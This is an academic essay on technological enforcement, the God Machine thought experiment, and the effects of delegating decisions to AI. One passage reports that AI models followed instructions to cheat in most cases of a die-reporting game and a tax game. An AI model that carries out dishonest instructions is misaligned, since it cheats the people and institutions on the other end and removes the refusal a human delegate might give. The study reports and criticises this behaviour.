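A person's overall freedom is *F* / (*F* + *U*), where *F* is the number of listed actions she is free to perform and *U* is the number that other people prevent. Natural obstacles don't count, so nobody is unfree because humans can't fly. Lucy adapts an example of Carter's with three actions: walking down a street, taking and drinking a neighbour's glass of orange juice, and walking away. I can do all three, but a geofence stops you from taking the juice. My score is 3/3 and yours is 2/3, and Lucy concludes that I have one more opportunity for agency than you.

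Lucy admits that the counting would be very complicated for whole societies. He mentions substitutes that Carter suggests, such as an international freedom index or a measure based on exchange value. He also notes the irony that counting what everyone does would be easier in a society with enough surveillance to run on technological management.

The method works for the orange juice because your options are mine with one removed, so the comparison is obvious without any arithmetic. The method is much less reliable when a change removes some options and adds others, as in Lucy's thought experiment.

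One difficulty is that Lucy gives the formula for agency as a ratio but later describes subtracting the unavailable actions from the available ones. The two methods always rank people in the same order when everyone has the same list of actions, but may not when the lists differ. Somebody with 3 available actions and 1 unavailable one scores 0.75 by the ratio and 2 by subtraction, while somebody with 30 available and 15 unavailable scores 0.67 and 15. New technology changes the list, so the choice of method could decide whether agency has gone up or down.

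The count also depends on how finely one divides actions into types. A limiter might count as removing one type of action (driving too fast) or dozens (such as overtaking a lorry at 70 mph or racing a friend). Lucy acknowledges that the method leaves out refraining and purely mental acts. It therefore counts the option of speeding but not a driver's decision not to speed, and that decision is what Brownsword wants to protect.

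The most serious problem is that dead people have no options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limiters take one type of action away from each of 1,000 drivers and save one person, who has 5,000 types of action open to her. The total rises by 4,000. Lucy's thought experiment includes cars that never crash, so the new world might contain more agency than the old one by his own measure. He could reply that one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss, but then the total is the wrong thing to count. The measure shows that it can make sense to speak of more or less agency, but not that replacing law with technology would reduce it.

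This also complicates Berber's dilemma, because preventing deaths and injuries protects agency too. But the people who lose options are often different from those who keep them, which a total doesn't show.

### Should it be possible to break the law?

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses "impossibility structures" to mean government measures that aim to make a crime practically impossible for everybody. A speed limiter that a judge orders for one reckless driver is not an impossibility structure, because her conviction justifies the restriction. If the government required the same limiter in every new car, it would be creating an impossibility structure and would need some other justification.

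Rich, an American law professor, accepts that nobody has a legal right to commit crimes, but Timo Rademacher, a German legal scholar, thinks a question remains. In a press release from idw, a German science news service, he points out that people have mostly decided for themselves whether to obey, because the state checks only a sample of what they do. Critics of automatic enforcement usually object that surveillance makes people timid, or that crude systems also block innocent acts. Rademacher expects these objections to weaken as the technology becomes more precise, so he uses the idea of a "right to violate the law" to look for limits that would still apply to a barrier that made no mistakes.

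The simplest argument for leaving laws breakable is that people sometimes need to break them in an emergency. A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital, and a captain may enter a forbidden port to escape a storm. Prosecutors usually don't charge such people, or a court accepts that they had no better choice. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of a speed camera that catches a man whose wife's waters have just broken. A judge can cancel his fine later, but could not undo the delay if his car had prevented him from speeding. Designers can add an exception for emergencies, and some speed systems let any driver override them, but Rich warns that people will abuse any exception.

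Unbreakable rules cause a bigger problem when the law is unjust. Rich argues that if nobody can break a law, nobody can challenge it by appealing a conviction. Virginia convicted Richard and Mildred Loving because their marriage broke its ban on marriage between white and non-white people, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down the ban in 1967. The Court struck down Texas's ban on gay sex in 2003 after John Lawrence and Tyron Garner challenged their convictions. Making laws unbreakable would also take away a form of protest. Civil-rights activists who sat at segregated lunch counters, and opponents of the Vietnam War who burned their draft cards, made their point partly by breaking the law in public.

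But people can also get into court without being convicted. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established a right to same-sex marriage across the United States, some of the couples had sued because officials refused them a marriage licence. That barrier gave them a case. People can therefore still challenge a barrier legally, as long as they know that it exists and who is responsible for it, and a court will hear them. COHUBICOL's demand that people be able to contest a norm in court may matter more here than the ability to disobey it.

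Rich also fears that barriers stifle debate, because a trial is public, whereas people may not notice a missing option or may not realise that the government removed it. The seat-belt interlock instead provoked debate, because millions of drivers encountered it every morning and knew whom to blame. The fear is more plausible for barriers that people can't see, such as a filter that silently drops a message.

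Custers makes a broader argument about how law changes, comparing lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but a species without any variation can't adapt. Similarly, if nobody disobeys the law, legislators and judges may not find out that its rules have become unfair. He thinks perfect enforcement would make them miss such signals, and he points to blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but legislators can also learn what people think by asking them. And blasphemy laws faded largely because officials lost interest in enforcing them. A barrier could fall out of use too, but someone would have to remember to switch it off. Like Rich, Custers says he isn't defending a right to break the law, but he wants enforcement to allow some leeway.

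### What the victims gain

The plainest argument against keeping crime possible is that people killed by drunk drivers gain nothing from the drivers' freedom to stay sober. Rich, who tests his ideas on a proposed sensor that would stop drunk people from driving, reports that crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths.

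The would-be offender may benefit as well. She avoids prison, and her family keeps her income. The police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. Because they choose where to set up checkpoints and whom to stop, prejudice can influence who gets caught. A sensor in every car would treat all drivers alike. But Rich sees some drawbacks for victims. If the police stop looking for a crime because it has become rare, the few people determined enough to get around the barrier may escape punishment, and they may be the most dangerous.

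Pointing to the harm victims suffer is a strong reply to anyone who would keep crime possible for the offender's sake. It is a weaker reply to the arguments from emergencies and unjust laws, because those arguments concern people other than the offender, such as a passenger bleeding in the back seat or a couple whom the law forbids to marry.

The type of offence matters too. In a 2012 newspaper article, Michael Rich wrote that perfect prevention may be good policy for strict-liability crimes, which don't depend on what the offender was thinking (summarised in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*). Drunk driving is usually one of them, so a sensor only has to measure alcohol. He considers the threat to freedom too great for most other crimes. For example, taking somebody else's coat isn't theft if you think it is yours. A barrier that responded only to the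 act would stop honest mistakes as well as thefts, and one that distinguished between them would have to monitor or alter people's thoughts.

The decision to make a rule unbreakable should also depend on how confident people are that the rule is right. Hardly anyone expects a future court to overturn the laws against drunk driving, but laws on protest, copyright and drugs are much more open to dispute. If one of those laws is bad, a barrier that enforced it perfectly could keep it in force for years after people would otherwise have stopped obeying it.

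## Is a person less free, or less good, if the worst acts are impossible?

Rich objected to barriers that would have to monitor or alter people's thoughts. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) imagines a computer that does both. If people lose something important when wrongdoing becomes impossible, they should lose it under this computer, because it stops them from deciding to do wrong as well as from doing it.

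### The God Machine

The God Machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets about it. A man who reached for a knife to kill his brother would put it down and believe the change of mind was his own.

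The machine leaves everything else alone, including the thinking that leads to small wrongs or to decent behaviour. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, give petty larceny and tax evasion as examples of wrongs that people could still commit. They set the limit there because they regard interference with freedom as bad in itself, so only the prevention of something worse, such as murder, can justify it.

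They don't expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They want to find out whether there is a good reason for most people's dislike of it. They also deny that it would improve anyone morally, since it wouldn't strengthen people's motivation to do right. The man with the knife might want to kill his brother again the next morning, and the machine would have to stop him again.

### The freedom to fall

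The best-known objection slightly predates the machine. Savulescu and Persson had proposed moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical treatments to make people more moral. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British bioethicist John Harris replied with a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that people can know what is good and still fail to do it. He argues that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", because if people couldn't fail, doing right would no longer be a choice.

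Harris recommends the old methods of making people better, such as reading widely and having parents teach their children to imagine being the person their actions affect. He also accepts laws, which give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it.

Harris's later book, *How to Be Good*, adds two objections specific to the God Machine. People would no longer learn from their moral mistakes, and nobody could regulate, challenge or review what the machine did. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) gives an example of what might go wrong. A machine capable of such fine moral distinctions would have to think for itself. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and then make all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, without the children ever knowing what they had missed.

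Harris is less clear about which freedom he wants to protect. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, points out that Harris sometimes writes about the freedom to do wrong and sometimes about the freedom to choose it. Harris also insisted in 2014 that his concern was liberty and not whether people deserve praise, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about virtue. Pugh makes the position consistent by drawing on Aristotle, for whom a good life consists in acting virtuously and not merely in having a virtuous character. On this reading, people are responsible in the way that matters only if their decisions can make a difference to the world. The God Machine would prevent every murder whatever people decided, so a decision not to murder would make no difference to the world.

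That standard seems too strict. Suppose two lifeguards are watching a beach, and one rescues a drowning child whom the other would otherwise have saved. The first lifeguard still deserves the credit for the rescue.

### Little Alex

Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, enjoys beating and raping people until the state puts him through a brutal aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he starts to do something violent, he becomes too sick to go through with it. The prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad might be better than a man who is forced to be good.

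The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this the Little Alex problem. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017), he admits that it is hard to see how a world without moral evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and do it. He still argues that the bad can sometimes be better than the good.

Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, objects that this argument treats moral freedom as good in itself. He thinks it is more likely an "axiological catalyst", something that changes the value of other things. A present means more if the giver didn't have to give it, and a beating is worse if the attacker freely chose it. If Danaher is right, Alex's freedom adds nothing good to his beatings, so it is no reason to let them continue.

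Hauskeller could answer that the freedom that makes Alex's cruelty worse also makes other people's kindness better, and that society may be unable to remove the cruelty without also removing the kindness. This is a fair objection to the Ludovico technique, which also leaves Alex unable to listen to Beethoven. It doesn't apply to the God Machine, because torture is not usually one of the options someone considers when deciding whether to give a friend a present.

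The chaplain is also wrong that Alex has lost the power to choose. As Pugh notes, the nausea starts only when Alex begins to form a violent intention. The treatment prevents him from acting on his choice, while the God Machine changes the choice.

### Frankfurt's argument

Harris's claim about virtue resembles the principle that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Many people accept this principle without thinking about it, and it would explain why "I had no choice" works as an excuse.

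In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) tried to refute the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Diéguez and Véliz retell his story in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom*. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if Jones hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as guilty as he would have been without Black's plan.

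Usually, whatever makes an act unavoidable also makes the person do it. If somebody forces my finger onto a trigger, the force makes my firing unavoidable and also explains it. Black's preparations make the shooting unavoidable but don't explain it, because Jones shoots for his own reasons. Frankfurt concludes that having no alternative excuses people only when that is why they acted as they did.

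*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply to Frankfurt's story, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some sign that Jones is about to change his mind, such as a moment's hesitation. Jones could have hesitated, so he had an alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* also rejects Frankfurt's argument, though it shares his view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

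A flicker seems too small to make the difference between guilt and innocence. Pugh describes a stronger version, in which Jones needs control over whether he or Black is the author of the shooting. This may save a form of the principle, but it doesn't help Harris, because people under the God Machine have the same control. Each of them can refrain from murder unaided or let the machine prevent it.

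### The idle mechanism and the locked room

Persson and Savulescu replace the murder with a good deed. Imagine that your brain contains a mechanism that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You consider the reasons and decide rightly, so the mechanism never runs. You decided for the same reasons as somebody without the mechanism, so if she deserves praise, you do too.

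Harris compares this to sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and says you are certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that you still stay freely if you stay because you want to. They also imagine that you don't know whether the door is locked and don't check because you are happy where you are. They say it would be odd if whether you stayed freely depended on the lock, when you had freely decided not to try the door.

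John Locke used the example of the locked room long before any of them. As Harris points out, Locke thought the man inside stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. Both sides can accept this, because Persson and Savulescu explain why the man stays, which is what praise and blame mostly depend on, while Harris describes what would happen if he tried to leave.

Harris shows that an option can matter to people who never use it. Suppose you are proud of your passport and find it reassuring, but the government has secretly cancelled it. Harris thinks this harms you even if you never travel or find out. He gives a similar example of a seriously ill man who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case he needs them, without knowing that the God Machine has swapped them for sugar pills.

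These examples work because people may reasonably want to be able to travel and, arguably, to choose when to die. A woman who has no wish to torture anyone doesn't necessarily lose something of value when torture becomes impossible, and it would be worrying if she found it reassuring to know that she could always torture somebody.

Harris also argues that anyone who gives up the principle of alternative possibilities must give up "ought implies can", the idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Persson and Savulescu reply that you could have a duty to stay in the locked room even though you can't leave, because a duty requires the ability to fulfil it, not the ability to break it. They add that Harris's argument assumes that moral duties can't exist if earlier causes determine what people do, although he says elsewhere that some version of the opposite view is probably right.

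### Lessons, laws and victims

Persson and Savulescu answer the point about moral mistakes by noting that people could still learn from lesser wrongs. Most people already learn that murder is wrong without committing it. Persson and Savulescu also quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abuse their little daughter. Ivan has heard that people need such things in order to know good and evil, and he asks why they should know it "when it costs so much". His question is hard to answer because the child suffers while somebody else learns the lesson.

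Harris thinks living under the machine would be like selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu compare it instead with living under laws, which restrict everyone but leave citizens of decent states with much freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes an earlier version of their comparison, from 2012. People already aren't free to commit serious crimes, they wrote, and the machine would make what is forbidden "strictly impossible".

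The comparison answers the charge of slavery well, since losing three or four terrible options is nothing like being owned. But it doesn't show that making forbidden acts impossible is harmless, and Persson and Savulescu concede that the machine goes further than law. The ability to break a rule matters most when the rule may be wrong. Persson and Savulescu try to avoid this problem by naming acts that hardly anyone defends, such as killing innocent people who have not consented. Even that wording leaves hard cases. A pilot may know that bombing an arms factory will kill the family next door, and somebody would have to decide whether the machine should stop him.

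Their answer to Harris's worry about challenging the machine is an elected assembly that would regularly review it. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and the reasons for blocking an act would grow stronger if people began to commit it often. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would always stay on a blacklist, and others would always stay on a white list of permitted acts. If members were about to move an act off either list, the machine would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germans elected Hitler in 1933. (President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, though his party had won the most seats.)

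This assembly is a weak safeguard because it can't correct the entries that would do the most damage if they were wrong. It would also struggle to find individual errors, because people don't notice when the machine has changed their minds. A surgeon might abandon an operation that the machine had wrongly classed as torture. She would remember only that she had decided against it, so she wouldn't know there was an error to appeal.

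Their main justification is the harm to victims, which they think vastly outweighs any good in the freedom to commit an atrocity. According to Pugh, Harris accepts that liberty can conflict with protecting victims and still puts liberty first. Pugh replies that victims need things like health and friends to live well, so preventing serious wrongs may protect the flourishing that the Aristotelian version of Harris's argument values. The case for protecting victims also doesn't depend on Frankfurt, because stopping a would-be murderer preserves all of his intended victim's freedom even if he loses some real freedom himself.

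### A power that stays unused

Robert Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that freedom depends on who has power over whom, as well as on what happens inside one person's mind. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master could interfere with all his plans but chooses not to. The slave can do as he likes, but he isn't free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. The techniques that the God Machine uses to prevent murder could also control people's motives in general. Sparrow concludes that the machine removes people's freedom altogether, and not only their freedom to fall.

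Persson and Savulescu can't answer this by saying that the mechanism doesn't intervene, because the master doesn't either. But "altogether" is too strong. On Pettit's view, a government need not dominate its citizens if they have real control over how it uses its power. An assembly that controlled the God Machine might therefore meet much of Sparrow's objection. Persson and Savulescu's assembly doesn't, because the machine controls its members on the most important questions. A fixed white list could protect people from a majority that wanted, say, to make protest impossible, but no later generation could undo what the lists' writers had decided.

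Sparrow also worries that a technology for altering people's motives would be misused. If people are too flawed to handle the technologies they already have, he sees little reason to trust them with this one. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them act for the right reasons.

Sparrow's argument about power applies well to real gatekeepers, since it doesn't require anyone to read minds or even to use the power. How much it matters depends on what else the device could do. A mechanical governor that caps a car's speed at 70 mph gives the manufacturer very little power over the driver. But if the manufacturer can change the cap or stop the car remotely, the driver depends on its goodwill even if it never does either. Sparrow himself thinks people can learn little from the God Machine about more ordinary ways of changing behaviour.

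### Praise when everybody knows

Unlike Jones, who doesn't know about Black, people in the God Machine's world know that the machine exists and what it is for. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that because of this, no one can justifiably be praised for not committing an atrocity. In the real world, a person who refrains from something terrible normally deserves some credit because she knows she could have done it. Under the machine she lacks that knowledge, so neither she nor anyone else has good grounds for praising her restraint.

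Garry Young also points out some odd consequences for victims. If the machine stepped in only at the last moment, a man whose neighbour came at him with an axe might feel no more frightened than he would on a rollercoaster. But he would still find out that his neighbour wanted to kill him, which would no doubt change their relationship. Young suggests that this may be a reason for the machine to intervene earlier.

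His argument shows that praise would be harder to justify, but not that nobody would deserve it. On Frankfurt's account, the important question is whether a person refrains only because she has to. A nurse who cares about her patients has the same reason not to poison them whether or not a machine would stop her. Outsiders would find it harder to tell her from a colleague who would poison patients if he could, since neither ever does.

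Some admirable acts would disappear, though. A soldier who refuses an order to shoot prisoners deserves great praise, and under the God Machine nobody would need to refuse. Harris is right that this world would contain less of one kind of virtue, but that loss is hard to regret when we consider the prisoners.

Real barriers sometimes give better evidence about character than the God Machine would. Virginia's speed limiter has to record each attempt to exceed the limit, so a judge could see whether a driver kept trying. A clean record is still ambiguous, since a driver may have stopped trying only because she knows she can't succeed.

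### When the barrier is real

Frankfurt's argument applies only to people whom the barrier never has to stop. A woman who wants to drive at 40 mph in a 45 mph zone does so for her own reasons, and she deserves the same credit with or without a limiter. A man who presses the pedal to the floor and is held at 45 mph by the limiter deserves no credit for his speed. The argument also gives no reason to think that he is as free as he was without the limiter. Anyone who wants to justify limiting him has to appeal to the people he might otherwise have hit.

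People also usually know about real barriers, and this affects how they think. Pugh cites Aristotle's view that people deliberate about what is in their power. A driver who knows that her car won't exceed the limit has no reason to ask whether she should, so she isn't in the same state of mind as a driver who considers speeding and decides against it. Persson and Savulescu's claim that the locked room leaves deliberation unchanged depends on the man not knowing about the lock, so it fails for drivers who know about the limit on their car. Their claim about praise can still hold, because a man who knows that the door is locked may still be staying for the conversation. But it covers only people whose own reasons would have been enough without the lock.

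People can also fight a barrier they know about, as American drivers fought the seat-belt interlock, but they can't fight a mechanism in their brain if they don't know it's there.

Most real gatekeepers act on the outside world without changing people's intentions. This makes them less intrusive than the God Machine and considerably weakens Harris's objections. A man whose car won't start because he is drunk has still chosen to drive drunk. Other people can blame him for that choice, and he can feel ashamed the next day and learn from it. The God Machine would have removed his decision to drive, and perhaps his memory of it.

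Societies already accept barriers of this kind. Pugh points out that prison prevents people from committing crimes by restricting what they can do, and that some countries keep offenders locked up after their sentences end because they still seem dangerous. Anyone who rejects every barrier because it removes the freedom to fall would have to object to these practices too. But a barrier that doesn't change people's intentions leaves them as dangerous as they were. The man whose car won't start may borrow his wife's. The God Machine wouldn't improve anyone's motives either, but a would-be murderer couldn't get around it by finding another weapon.

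The God Machine also prevents only atrocities, while real gatekeepers mostly deal with much less serious acts. Persson and Savulescu wouldn't let their machine stop a petty thief, so their argument gives no direct support to a barrier against fare dodging or small overpayments of benefits. Speeding is a harder case, because a single fast trip rarely hurts anybody but enough of them will kill someone. A speed limiter also interferes much less than a machine that changes minds, so less harm should be enough to justify it. A barrier must still prevent something worse than the interference, but whether it does has to be judged for each device, using evidence about how much harm the device prevents.

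Finally, the God Machine in the original story makes no mistakes, though critics sometimes add them. In the interview *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu says the trouble with real God Machines is that "they aren't perfect", and that misusing them could restrict freedom enormously. He would still consider an ankle bracelet that could detect when an adult was about to sexually abuse a child and immobilise the adult until help came. He wouldn't use such a device on people going to a protest, and he thinks constant surveillance for trivial offences, such as running a red light on an empty road, would be very burdensome.

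Even the bracelet would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people wear one and each has 1,000 harmless encounters with children a year, in shops, on buses or at home. If the bracelet wrongly immobilises its wearer in only one in 10,000 of these encounters, it will do so 1,000 times a year. If it also stops 50 real attacks a year, about 95% of its interventions will be mistakes.

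Preventing 50 attacks on children might well justify immobilising some innocent people by mistake. But those people would still be harmed, and the philosophical defence of the God Machine doesn't cover that harm. Persson and Savulescu can say that a torturer has no right to torture, but that argument doesn't apply to a father whose bracelet immobilises him while he is lifting his daughter out of the bath.

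## What does handing over decisions do to the people who hand them over?

Berber expects people to grow passive once machines make the hard decisions for them, and she takes much of this from Danaher. If they are right, relying on a gatekeeper gradually makes people worse at deciding or less willing to decide. This is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could support or weaken it.

### Danaher's crisis of moral patiency

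In a 2019 article, Danaher argued that automation could push people from acting as moral agents towards living as moral patients, who receive benefits that somebody or something else arranges. He contrasts small children, who mostly receive care, with a philosophy student who reads an argument for giving to charity, decides it is right and reorganises her life around it. He thinks the balance between being an agent and being a patient also matters politically, because liberal states base people's rights partly on their capacity to act as moral agents.

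Danaher accepts that losing one area of life to machines would do little harm, because people can use their judgement elsewhere. His argument therefore depends on machines taking over nearly everywhere, and he points to three trends. Robots and software replace people at work. Algorithms take over much of law and government, so people without jobs can't just turn to public life. Digital assistants help people choose their partners, diets and exercise, which leaves them less to decide at home.

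Danaher expects government officials to keep their posts but decide less. Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing somebody welfare because she may be committing fraud, and an official approves the refusal without understanding the reason or feeling able to question it. The official still acts, but Danaher thinks he is little more than a "rubber stamp" because he has made no moral judgement of his own.

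The third trend is the weakest, since someone whose watch keeps reminding her to go running still has to run. In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) replies that Danaher needs to show that people will largely give in to the temptation to over-rely on AI. Danaher hopes his warning will prompt people to resist.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for a related fear, that people become worse at moral judgement when they stop practising it. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, accepts that people have to rely on authorities to simplify their moral choices, but worries that computer systems could spare them so much moral thinking that their "moral muscles" waste away and they can no longer question the practices of their own society. Danaher's official may approve a cruel refusal because he can't see the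 reasons for it, but an official who had lost the skill of moral judgement could read the whole file and still not notice that the refusal was cruel.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose software takes over from a nurse who decides which emergency patients the doctor sees first. She immediately has fewer decisions to make. If she still has to confirm the order on a screen, she may stop feeling that the decision is hers. After a few years, she may also have lost the skill to prioritize patients well if the software fails.

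She could suffer any of these losses without the others. A nurse who moves to another ward the next day has lost the occasions to decide but is just as skilled. A nurse who confirms every recommendation may still lie awake over a patient who waited too long.

The easiest effect to establish is that people lose occasions to exercise judgement, because removing human decisions is often the purpose of the machine. Robodebt, for example, raised debts without an officer reading each file, as one had done before. That supports Danaher's claim about single tasks, but not his forecast that people will run out of places to exercise judgement. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even truthful, non-coercive systems can narrow people's choices by making recommendations that gradually change what people want. Its evidence comes from simulations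 of simple artificial agents, so it shows only that this could happen.

### Do people feel less responsible?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a 6 every time earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

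| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train it | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

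In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The main results also held for the numbers reported, but turning the dial at random would raise those too. The result for rules is more convincing because, to cheat, these participants had to tell the machine, for instance, to report a 6 when the die showed a 3, which is as plain a lie as typing in the 6 themselves. About a quarter still asked for some cheating, which the researchers hadn't expected.

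Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to see themselves as cheats. That fits the pattern, but their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear result. The experiments therefore show that people behave differently when they delegate, but a loss of felt responsibility is only one possible explanation. The experiments also don't show whether people become less honest in the rest of their lives.

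The effect also doesn't seem to depend much on whether the delegate is a machine. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the person and those for the AI. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

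When told to cheat fully, human delegates complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The AI models complied in about 60% of cases in the tax game and 95% in the die game. All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often. But a person who delegates to a machine loses the chance that another person will refuse.

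Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studies a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them. It also cites an older experiment in which people who delegated to other people tended to choose delegates who would give away the least money. The effect of delegating may therefore depend more on what the task rewards than on whether a machine carries it out.

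People may also delegate to avoid blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 participants in Germany solved ten logic puzzles each. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on one of their own answers or one of a delegate's. Some could delegate to a person, and others to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

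When the answer was wrong, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own work. People who had delegated to a human received €0.83, compared with €0.73 for those who had not delegated. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and not by much (p = 0.041, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time). Delegating made no significant difference to pay when the answer was right.

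This is weak evidence that machines shield people from blame better than other people do. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between €1.30 and €0.83, so the gap could easily be chance. Participants didn't clearly delegate to the algorithm to avoid blame, either. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which was not a significant difference, and people mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

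The experiment also measured how much other people blamed the delegators, not how guilty the delegators felt. Feier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, in which people who shared a decision with a machine didn't report significantly different levels of guilt or responsibility from people who shared it with another person. Whether delegating actually makes people less responsible is a separate question from how they feel or how others treat them.

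### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

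In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. This six-percentage-point drop is worrying because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancer.

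But lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, and the number of unaided examinations fell by only about a fifth. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience would be unlikely to lose much skill from such a drop in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. If so, they lost attention or a sense of responsibility rather than skill.

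Something else may also have changed, because even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. That was lower than before they had it, although not significantly so after adjustment, whereas randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

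A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often an examination found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

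The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because it tested doctors after the software was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a modest decline, especially among the less experienced doctors, who had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases and could have improved enough to hide it.

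A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. In examinations without the software, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates didn't change significantly. But the study took place at a single centre, and some of the researchers had developed the software, as an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out.

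*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider evidence on AI in diagnosis and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. Of the nine studies the review appraises in detail, only the Polish one examines lost skill. Adding the Norwegian and Okumura studies makes the case for lasting deskilling look even weaker.

None of these studies tests moral skill. A laboratory can't confirm that a decision was unkind in the way it can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. Researchers could test for moral deskilling by giving officials difficult cases before and after a year of using software, and checking whether they still notice facts that should trouble them, such as that an applicant missed a deadline because her child was in hospital.

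### Courts, calculators and unwelcome choices

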